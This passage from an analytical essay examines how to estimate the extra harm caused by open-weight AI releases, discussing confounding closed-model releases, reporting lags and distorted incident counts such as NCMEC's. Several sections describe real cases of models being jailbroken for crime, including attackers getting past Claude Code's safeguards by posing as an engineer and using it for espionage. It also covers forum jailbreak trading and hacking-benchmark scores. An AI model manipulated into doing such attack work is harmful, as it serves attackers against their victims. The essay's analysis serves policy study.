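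Chainabuse also absorbed a competitor after ChatGPT's release. Gomez and colleagues, who collected data from the older site BitcoinAbuse, report that it began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023. By their counts, BitcoinAbuse had been receiving about 630 reports a week that year. If all of those had moved to Chainabuse, its weekly reports would have risen by 630 in a single step about 27 weeks after ChatGPT's release. A straight line fitted through such a step rises by about 20 weekly reports each week, twice the change in trend that Luu and Samuel found. The redirect could therefore explain the entire change in trend if half of BitcoinAbuse's users had followed it. It could not explain the jump, because a late step makes the estimated jump smaller, by about 200 reports a week if everyone switched.

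This calculation assumes that BitcoinAbuse's older reports are missing from the series. On 11 October 2023, the day after the series ends, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all earlier reports into one platform. If Luu and Samuel collected their data after the merger, some of the records from before May 2022 might come from BitcoinAbuse, and the redirect would matter less. But BitcoinAbuse received about 54,000 reports in 2021, and the fitted line for Chainabuse gives only about 33,000 for that year, so the series can't contain all of them.

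Reports to a single site can also change a great deal without any AI release. BitcoinAbuse received 102,721 reports in 2020 and 54,000 in 2021, a fall of nearly half. The site did not validate submissions, and Gomez and colleagues found that spam dominated three of its six categories. The amount of money sent to scams and the number of reports can also move in opposite directions. Cimpanu (2023), in *Crypto-crime volumes went down in 2022, ransomware payments too*, reported that the volume of cryptocurrency transactions linked to scams fell in 2022, a year when the fitted number of Chainabuse reports was rising. Falling cryptocurrency prices may account for part of that difference.

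AbuseIPDB publishes only the most recent 30 days of reports, so Luu and Samuel rebuilt the history from copies saved by the Internet Archive. If the archive saved fewer copies in some months of 2022 than in 2023, reports would be missing from the earlier period, making the later one look worse. Luu and Samuel don't say how many days lack a copy. Many reports also come from software, because companies can connect their security systems directly to AbuseIPDB. A large company that connects its servers for the first time adds reports even if attacks on it haven't increased.

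### A thirteenfold rise with no earlier trend

Security companies also publish before-and-after figures. In October 2023 SlashNext (2023), which sells protection against malicious messages, reported that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265%, or nearly 14-fold, since the fourth quarter of 2022. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said that such a rise in the period when ChatGPT launched was "not a coincidence". Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) quotes the report's explanation that chatbots and jailbreaks helped more criminals launch sophisticated attacks quickly.

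SlashNext compared two levels of phishing and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. The period it studied begins in October 2022, so at most two months of data come from before ChatGPT's release, which is too little to show whether phishing was already rising quickly.

It's also unclear what the increase is relative to. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it examined. SlashNext detected an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. If it saw 1% of the world's email, Osterman Research estimates, that would be about nine messages in every million. Detections can also rise without phishing becoming more common, because a growing company scans more email and a better detector catches a larger share of the malicious messages. If, hypothetically, SlashNext scanned three times as many messages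 by the end of the period and caught twice as large a share of the malicious ones, a 1,265% increase in detections would mean that phishing had become about 2.3 times as common.

The figures contain some evidence for Harr's explanation. Credential phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, rose by 967%, while phishing overall rose by 1,265%, so other kinds must have risen by even more. Text-based messages aimed at businesses, where a chatbot's help with writing is most useful, made up 68% of all the phishing emails. But credential phishing still rose about tenfold, which could also mean that something increased every category at once, such as the number of customers.

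Other records show no comparable rise. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain-name programme. Numbers remained stable after that. These series count different things from SlashNext. For example, if filters block more emails, SlashNext's count can rise while the number of people who complain to the FBI stays the same. Still, it would be surprising if phishing had increased nearly fourteenfold without either record showing it.

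Lukošiūtė and Swanda think the drop in phishing after Freenom closed suggests that writing emails is not what limits phishing. Criminals also need web addresses and other infrastructure, which ChatGPT cannot supply. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better prose might not help them. They also allow that criminals may be adopting AI gradually and that phishing could increase later. If an analyst had studied an AI model released in March 2023, the loss of Freenom's free web addresses would have looked like a large effect of that model.

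### Evidence from the attackers' own files

No published study appears to have fitted even a simple interrupted time series to recorded harm around the release of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3. Luu and Samuel note that Hugging Face hosts more than 1.7 million customised models and argue that current governance does not reach people who run models privately. Their concern may be justified, but the jump in their data cannot support it, because the service released on 30 November 2022 was closed. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about three months later, so any effect of open weights would be mixed into the trend after November 2022.

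The closest claim about open-weight models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. According to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried in August 2026, TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. DeepSeek's models were generally the most popular because they are capable, cheap to run and easy to customise, and they refuse few hacking requests.

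TeamT5 has better evidence than SlashNext that attackers used AI. It obtained scripts and logs that show hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code, which takes advantage of software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's web domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

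Researchers could not always tell which model the attackers had used, and open weights make this harder. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company that offers a model through an API can add watermarks or other labels to its output, but people who run a model themselves can omit or remove them.

The published claim that attacks more than doubled comes without a starting number, dates or earlier trend. It also counts from when the groups chose to adopt AI. A group that receives more money or more ambitious orders might adopt new tools and attack more targets in the same year, in which case the attacks would have increased anyway. Comparing these groups with similar ones that had not adopted AI would be useful. TeamT5 may also have become better at finding attacks, especially if hackers who use AI leave more scripts and logs behind.

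The story doesn't establish whether the hackers downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used the company's own service. Customising a model suggests that at least some ran their own copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the time between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one, the time attackers take to switch, and the attacks they carry out. TeamT5's files are evidence of attacks, but they don't show how quickly hackers adopted DeepSeek-R1 after January 2025, which an analyst would need to know to choose a sensible window around that date.

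TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, and its researchers believe the model is too expensive for hackers to run. This is plausible because the weights take up 1.56 TB. But Moonshot published them only on 27 July, so attackers had a few weeks at most to adopt K3, and TeamT5 had the same few weeks to detect any attacks. The lack of incidents is therefore weak evidence about the harm K3 will eventually do.

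Chinese hackers were also using American closed models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move around inside its systems. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer. Another security firm, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots from a startup of about ten people that sold hacking tools to at least four groups. During an attack on a Western think tank, the startup had used ChatGPT to help build software to decrypt an employee's stolen Signal messages. Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations in September 2025.

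These cases make it hard to attribute the extra attacks to open weights, because some of the same hackers would probably have used Claude or ChatGPT if DeepSeek had not been available. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that their safeguards take much more effort to bypass. The marginal effect of DeepSeek's weights is therefore the number of attacks that this extra effort would have prevented, plus any that closed models could not have helped with. TeamT5's figure cannot be used to separate these from other attacks that AI tools made possible.

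## Closed models that advanced at the same time

The hackers TeamT5 tracked used Claude and ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept improving those two closed models. A rise in harm after an open-weight release may therefore be due to a closed model released a few weeks earlier or later.

| Open-weight release | Closed release before it | Closed releases after it |
|---|---|---|
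| Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 (33 days) | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 (51 days) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | o1 in OpenAI's API, 17 December 2024 (34 days) | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 (11 days); Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 (35 days) |
| Kimi K3 as a hosted service, 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 (7 days) | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 (8 days) |
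| Kimi K3's weights, 27 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 (3 days) | |

Like R1, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models in general help criminals, harm would have started rising in autumn 2024 and kept rising through R1's release date. Whether Opus 5 came out before or after K3 depends on which release date is used for K3.

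When people are slow to adopt a model, its harm has to be measured over a long period after its release, and a longer period includes the releases of more models. The 26 weeks after Llama 3.1 405B include the releases of o1-preview and o1, and end the day after DeepSeek published R1. The usable window for K3 may be even shorter. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, 100 days after K3's, and that K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 on the company's own hacking benchmark even without hacking data in its training. Any extra harm after K3.1 Pro's release could come from either model.

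### Two gradual effects a few weeks apart

The invented series from earlier has a flat average of 100 reports a week, with random variation of about 10. Suppose a closed model comes out five weeks before an open-weight one, roughly the gap between o1 and R1. Criminal use of each grows steadily for 26 weeks, by which time the closed model adds 15 reports a week and the open-weight model adds 5.

An analyst who ignores the closed model and fits an effect that grows gradually from the open-weight release date will estimate that the release adds about 23 reports a week. That is more than the combined effect of the two models, because reports were already rising when the weights came out.

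Including both releases in the regression removes this bias, but the two estimates are then very imprecise:

| | True effect (reports a week) | Standard error after 26 weeks | Standard error after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 15 | ±15 | ±11 |
| Open-weight model | 5 | ±19 | ±12 |
| Both together | 20 | ±5 | ±2 |

The analyst can measure the combined effect fairly well but can't tell how much each model contributed. The models' uptake curves have nearly the same shape, so slightly raising one model's estimated effect and lowering the other's fits the data almost equally well. After 26 weeks, a typical 95% interval for the open-weight model's effect would run from about −30 to +40.

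Those standard errors are also too small, because they assume that the analyst knows the earlier level of reports and how quickly criminals adopt each model, that reports arrive independently, and that no third model appears for a year. If the two releases were three days apart, as Opus 5 and K3's weights were, the standard error for the open-weight model after 26 weeks would be about 200 reports a week.

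### Counterfactual or confounder

A closed service that criminals could already jailbreak before the release does not bias the estimate, provided that the service stays the same. In the invented example used to define the marginal effect, incidents rise from 1,040 a month to 1,060 when a developer publishes weights. Misuse of the closed service accounts for 40 incidents a month in both periods, so it cancels out in the subtraction, which gives the correct marginal effect of 20 a month.

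Offenders could have used a jailbroken ChatGPT instead, which is a good reason to expect open-weight models to have a small marginal effect. But it doesn't show that such a study overestimated the effect, because offenders who had that option could already have been using it before the open-weight model's release.

In a 2024 post complaining about press coverage, the apparent developers of a chatbot for criminals wrote that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an early open-weight model, and that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report the post in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, their study of CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. If the developers were right, GPT-J's marginal effect on their customers was close to zero. However, they had a reason to play down a product that had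 brought them unwanted attention.

If a closed service's safeguards, price or ability change near the release date, the service becomes a confounder, meaning another cause of harm that changes at around the same time. The rows below extend the example, with figures in incidents per month.

| Change in closed services | Before | After, without the release | After, with the release | Before-and-after estimate | True effect of the release |
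|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,060 | +20 | +20 |
| Stronger safeguards | 1,040 | 1,025 | 1,060 | +20 | +35 |
| A more capable model | 1,040 | 1,070 | 1,085 | +45 | +15 |
| A price cut in response to the release | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,070 | +30 | +30 |

In the second row, better safeguards on closed models would have prevented 15 incidents a month, but the offenders switch to the open-weight model. Harm therefore doesn't fall, and the comparison doesn't count those 15 incidents as an effect of the release. In the third row, a better closed model would have raised harm even without the release, but the comparison attributes that increase to the release.

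Something like the situation in the second row may have occurred around R1's release. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had early success with jailbreaking but grew frustrated after late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many users reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models. Others shared jailbreaks that keep working indefinitely on open-weight models run offline.

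The timing is approximate, since it comes from reading posts rather than from a measured series. If closed services did become harder to misuse in the months around January 2025, a before-and-after comparison would understate R1's marginal effect. The arrival of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would bias the estimate upward. Nobody seems to have measured either change well enough to tell which was larger.

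Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking safeguards through the prices that some forum users charge for sexualised images of real people made with jailbroken or poorly protected models. These prices could indicate how hard the safeguards are to get around. One seller in 2023 asked $1 for a picture and $75 for 90. An analyst could use a series of such prices to control for safeguards on image models, but a new open-weight image model would also lower the price. Controlling for price could then remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

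### When the closed company is responding

If an open-weight release causes a closed company to cut its prices or offer a better model for free, any harm that results is part of the release's total effect. The company's response is a mediator, a step through which the release causes harm, and an analyst who controls for it will underestimate that effect.

OpenAI's o3-mini is the clearest candidate for a closed model that advanced at the same time as R1. OpenAI (2025) released it on 31 January, 11 days after DeepSeek published R1's weights. *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (Axios, 2025) reported that it was the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI* (McKay) reported that developers also paid 93% less per token (the unit of text that companies charge for) than they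 did for o1.

OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024, before R1 was released, so it would probably have launched the model even without R1. R1 may have affected the launch date, the price or the decision to include free users, but the order of events isn't enough to show that it did. If R1 brought the launch forward by two weeks, for example, only the harm o3-mini caused in those two weeks should be attributed to R1.

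In the last row of the table above, the release adds 20 incidents directly and 10 through cheaper access to a closed model. If the company had planned the same price cut anyway, there would have been 1,050 incidents without the release, so the release would have added 20 rather than 30. An analyst who cannot establish why the company cut its price should report both figures. The right figure also depends on the question. Someone judging whether DeepSeek should have published R1 needs the total, including competitors' responses, but someone estimating how much harm people did with R1's weights should leave those responses out.

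### How far open-weight models lagged in 2026

How much harm an open-weight release adds also depends on what closed models could already do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) concluded that leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

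AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a data analyst might manage to those for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking even then, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated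 what open-weight models can do.

A lag of several months between the closed and open-weight releases can help an analyst separate their effects. Harm should start rising when the closed model appears if criminals benefit as soon as any model has a new ability, and months later if they need open weights. In the invented series, increasing the gap from 5 weeks to 17 reduces the standard error of the open-weight model's estimated effect after 26 weeks from ±19 to about ±6, which is still larger than the true effect of 5. Other models also tend to be released during the gap. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both released in April 2026, between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and AISI ranks them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

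Open-weight models may also add harm by being cheaper, even when they are less capable. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who needs many attempts might prefer a weaker model at a seventieth of the price. Real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts.

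The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is harder to interpret. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, against 76.2% for the leading US models. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage a model reaches towards a working exploit. K3 never reached the last stage, running any code on the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and the US models completed 28.5.

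NIST explains that the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are protections that a company adds around a model. The public versions have those safeguards on. Switching them off makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but criminals generally can't do the same. The 44-point gap is therefore between K3 and versions of the US models that most criminals could not get. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, adds that the testers did not name the US models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the public versions.

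K3's marginal effect depends on how much hacking help an offender could get from the public versions. At one extreme, an offender can get past every safeguard and use the full 76.2% ability, so K3 offers nothing new except lower cost or more privacy. At the other extreme, an offender gets no help from closed models and has to rely on GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4%, so K3 improves their score by about 8 points. K3's own safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting exploits or attacks.

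Most offenders probably fall between these extremes. A useful test would give people with ordinary criminal skills limited time with the public US models and record how far they got. Kapoor and colleagues call for this kind of check in their framework.

Safeguards on closed models may also have affected K3's abilities. The Decoder notes that a US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking, which might explain why K3 did worse on this test than on general ones. This explanation is speculative and relies on an allegation. If it is correct, a weaker filter at Anthropic could have made another company's open-weight model more dangerous.

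### What offenders used

Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on which models criminals use. They collected 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025 that contained words such as "AI", "GPT", "prompt" or "model". Two of the researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads in detail, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Hughes and colleagues found that most users had adopted mainstream products rather than tools built for crime. The products mainly affected activities that were already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. People who already had technical skills used chatbots to save time on ordinary programming. Beginners gained little, partly because they could already get ready-made scripts. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw.

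They also concluded that safeguards "have some clear positive effects", even though determined users can get around them. A jailbreak that works for only a week is a poor basis for a large criminal business. This supports the idea that open weights have an additional effect, because their users don't depend on jailbreaks that may soon stop working. But forum users also complained that the open-weight models they could run themselves were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results. For many of them, an open-weight model was a poor replacement for a closed one whose jailbreak had stopped working.

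Hughes and colleagues counted mentions of mainstream products over time, searching for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity but not DeepSeek or Llama. Their graphs therefore can't show whether interest in DeepSeek rose after January 2025. In individual threads, they found a tutorial from the first quarter of 2025 on using DeepSeek's R1 to disguise malicious software. A more experienced user replied that if this was the next generation of malware, security analysts would have an easy job. Some offenders were evidently trying R1 within weeks of its release, but this doesn't show that it helped them.

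The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about closed criminal groups or state hackers. People who have found a profitable method may also keep quiet about it, although Hughes and colleagues would have expected to see someone selling tools or services based on it. The data end in December 2025, before the 2026 models in AISI's tests came out.

State-backed Chinese hackers had already made more extensive use of a closed model by then, when they targeted about 30 organisations with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the work, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Their targets included technology companies,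 banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Qasim (2025) reports that they breached only a small number.

Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal based on the high failure rate of such attacks. They note that, by Anthropic's account, the group used AI to run widely available tools at greater scale, without inventing new techniques.

A regression that only compared espionage before and after R1's release in January 2025 would attribute some of this campaign's harm to DeepSeek, although the attackers used a closed model. Anthropic first offered Claude Code five weeks after R1, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and detected the campaign almost seven months after that.

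The campaign also suggests that open weights help state hackers differently from beginners. For state hackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards, the marginal effect of open weights is mostly the harm the hackers can do when nobody interrupts them. This group got past Claude's safeguards, so it did not need open weights to get help. But Anthropic noticed and disrupted the activity, which no developer could have done if the group had run a model on its own computers.

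## Reporting lags, attention and changes in what is counted

The public knows about the Claude Code espionage campaign because Anthropic could examine the activity on its own service and chose to publish what it found. Whether a case is recorded depends on circumstances like these, so the reporting rate (p in the ratio of reports before and after a release) can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm.

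*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each stage lets 80% of cases through, the database records about 26% of real incidents. If each stage lets 85% through, it records about 38%, so the recorded total rises by 44% with no increase in harm.

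### A false fall after a release

Suppose 100 incidents happen each month, both before and after a release. People report 40% of them in the same month, 30% one month later, 20% two months later and 10% three months later. An analyst downloads the data at the end of the fourth month after the release.

| Month after release | Share reported so far | Reports if incidents stay at 100 | Reports if incidents rise to 125 |
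|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 125 |
| 2 | 90% | 90 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 70 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 75% | 75 | 93.75 |

Reports for the months before the release are complete, at 100 a month. Recorded incidents therefore appear to fall by 25% after the release if the actual number has not changed, and by 6% if it has risen by a quarter. With no change in the actual number, only 40 of the first month's 100 incidents would have been recorded by the end of that month.

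Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, because hospitals and laboratories send in results late. The usual correction, often called nowcasting, is to estimate how long reports take to arrive, using older cases, and then scale up the recent counts:

**N̂ₜ = nₜ / F(a)**

Here nₜ is the number of incidents in month t that people have reported so far, a is how long ago that month was, and F(a) is the share of incidents that people normally report within that time. In the example, the 40 reports for the latest month become 40 / 0.4 = 100, and the 70 for the month before become 70 / 0.7 = 100.

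Estimating F requires the date each incident happened and the date it entered the records. The incidents must also be old enough for all their reports to have arrived. If an analyst uses only the four months after the release, and 160 of the 300 reports received so far came in the month of the incident, the analyst will estimate that people report 53% of incidents in that month. The real figure is 40%, but the slow reports are still missing. Scaling up the counts with these estimated delays leaves a false fall of about 12%.

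The correction also makes estimates for recent months less precise. A count of 40 typically varies by about 6, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives 100 ± 16, compared with ±10 for a complete count of 100.

Nowcasting fails if the reporting delays change. Suppose a release gets a lot of press coverage and people start reporting faster, with 60% of reports arriving in the month of the incident and 25%, 10% and 5% over the next three months, while the number of incidents stays at 100 a month. If the analyst corrects the counts using the old delays, the estimates for the four months are 100, 106, 121 and 150, which looks like criminals gradually adopting the new model.

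An analyst can check whether reporting delays have changed by comparing how many reports arrive in the first and second months after each incident. If the ratio moves from 40:30 to 60:25 around the release date, the old delays no longer apply. But the latest month has only first-month reports, so the analyst can't tell faster reporting from more incidents. Waiting for the slow reports is safer, although more models may come out in the meantime.

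### Databases that add old cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its *Apps and Summaries* page charts the time between each incident and its first news report. The further delay before the case enters the database can be much longer. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026. By the dates in the list, 88 happened before May, including 53 before 2026, and the oldest are from 2020.

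Many of these cases were added because someone searched for them. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search back through the local press, which produced about 15 entries. For the previous roundup, he had searched Balkan news and fact-checking services and added fake medical adverts from 2023 and 2024. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Nowcasting can't correct for these clusters because a month's count is never complete and the delay depends on which country's news someone searches next.

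Backfilling affects annual totals too. Stanford HAI, a research institute that publishes a yearly AI Index, reported 123 AIID incidents for 2023. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to 149. Because the 2023 total had had an extra year of backfilling, the comparison probably understated the growth in records. Comparing the two totals as first published gives a rise of 89%, but that comparison is fair only if contributors searched equally hard in both years.

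*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incident data of this kind usually reflect how people report more than how often incidents happen. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases including the AIID, adds that such records favour acute, alarming events that reach a court or regulator. Slow harms can therefore increase greatly without changing the count.

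### Attention and labels

Suppose there are 1,000 scams a month, and people label 10% of them as involving AI. If heavy press coverage, such as DeepSeek-R1 received in late January 2025, raises this to 15%, recorded AI scams rise from 100 to 150 even though the total number of scams hasn't changed. Atherton told TIME that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that journalists may cover individual incidents less as AI becomes routine, which could lower the recorded number.

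One remedy is to count all scams, whether or not anyone mentions AI. In this example the total stays at 1,000, so the extra 50 AI scams are not extra harm. The total would also stay flat if scammers really had started using AI, but only for scams they would have carried out anyway. But a small effect is hard to detect in a much larger total. Another remedy is to have people judge, by the same criteria, whether AI was involved in a random sample of cases from both periods, with the dates removed.

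The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that processes news articles automatically. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's count reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, while the AIID recorded 362 in all of 2025. Such a large difference must come mostly from what each one counts.

The OECD monitor's entry *Generative AI Drives Surge in Sophisticated Phishing Attacks Worldwide* comes from press coverage of a study by the security company Zscaler. Its AI-generated note describes attackers' use of generative AI in phishing with more than 159 million "hits" in 2024, and classifies this as an AI incident. The first articles date from 22 July 2025, so an analyst who sorted entries by article date would count phishing from 2024 as harm after R1's release. The monitor later added articles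 about a different company, Kaspersky, to the same entry.

Another entry, the OECD's *AI-Enhanced Phishing Attacks Cause Surge in Cybersecurity Incidents Globally*, records a report by the security company Acronis of a 222% rise in email attacks during 2023. Each of these entries counts as one incident, as a single deepfake would. The monitor is also a poor check on security companies' figures, because some of its entries report those same figures.

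The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the volume of AI news roughly corrects for attention. But that volume also rises for reasons unrelated to harm, such as stock prices and product launches, which would make the share fall even if harm were constant.

### One company and a million reports

The largest known distortion of this kind is in figures from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. US online companies must report such material when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

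Llama 3.1 405B and R1 both came out within a few weeks of the start of a half-year, so half-yearly counts are convenient for comparing the periods before and after each release. The first-half counts in the table come from HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The second-half counts are the full-year totals minus the first-half counts.

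| Period | AI-linked reports | Reports from Amazon's AI division |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 6,835 | Unknown |
| July–December 2024 (after Llama 3.1 405B) | About 60,000 | At most 30,759 |
| January–June 2025 (after R1) | 440,419 or 485,000 | 380,000 |
| July–December 2025 | About 1 million | About 720,000 |

Reports rose about ninefold after Llama 3.1 405B and seven- or eightfold after R1, but Amazon accounts for most of the second rise. According to a Bloomberg investigation in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company had been scanning data it had collected to train AI models for matches with known images of real victims. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

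Amazon's reports from checking its training data made up about 73% of the AI-linked reports in 2025. Amazon later had people review these 1,098,047 reports. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, which Amazon retracted.

The reporting form made this hard to see because it has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, text prompts, uploads to chatbots and material found in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had already learned from interviews that companies used the box in different ways. By her account, the press treated Amazon's reports as a flood of AI-generated images for six months, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the coverage.

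Even without Amazon's reports, the number for 2025 depends on the definition. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and its breakdown by category support all of these:

| What the analyst counts | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Everything linked to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's training-data reports | About 400,000 |
| Offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material | More than 182,000 |
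| Only users generating or possessing it | More than 7,000 |

The 182,000 reports include about 145,000 of people using AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no record of what they typed. In more than 133,000 other reports, NCMEC had too little information to tell how AI was involved.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". An NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The later breakdown doesn't support the official's statement for AI-linked reports in general, though the official may have meant reports about training data.

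Reports from sources other than Amazon rose sharply. If all of Amazon's 30,759 reports in 2024 carried the AI label, the other reports rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000. If none did, the increase was sixfold. A study by the child-safety institute Childlight compared the 400,000 with the 4,700 from 2023 and cautioned that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

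OpenAI, a closed developer, filed 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. According to MediaPost, citing Wired, it was reporting about 80 times as often as a year earlier. The increase could reflect more users, more misuse or better detection, none of which would be an effect of R1's weights. OpenAI and Amazon together filed 455,000 reports, more than the smaller of the two published totals for those six months, so the totals must have been compiled in different ways.

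A change in the law can have a similar effect. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse material. Reports of trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, and HSToday reports that NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the Act. Because R1 was released during this period, an analyst who didn't know about the law could mistake the increase for an effect of AI.

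NCMEC's data also include a rare measure of how often reporting companies apply the AI label. From January 2023 to December 2025, companies marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified 158,000. If the staff were right and found all of them, companies labelled about 7%. If companies had labelled 14%, their count would have doubled with no increase in AI-generated material.

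Better evidence of growth comes from organisations whose staff assess the images. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity, confirmed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. A service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken down had already received 420 reports of apparently faked images, more than the 397 in 2025. The foundation's total still depends on how many images its analysts examine, but a change in a company's scanning threshold would not explain the rise in reports from children.

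### Closed misuse is easier to see

Nobody can monitor downloaded models the way the developer of a closed model monitors its own service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that it is hard even to find out how widely people use downloaded models. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

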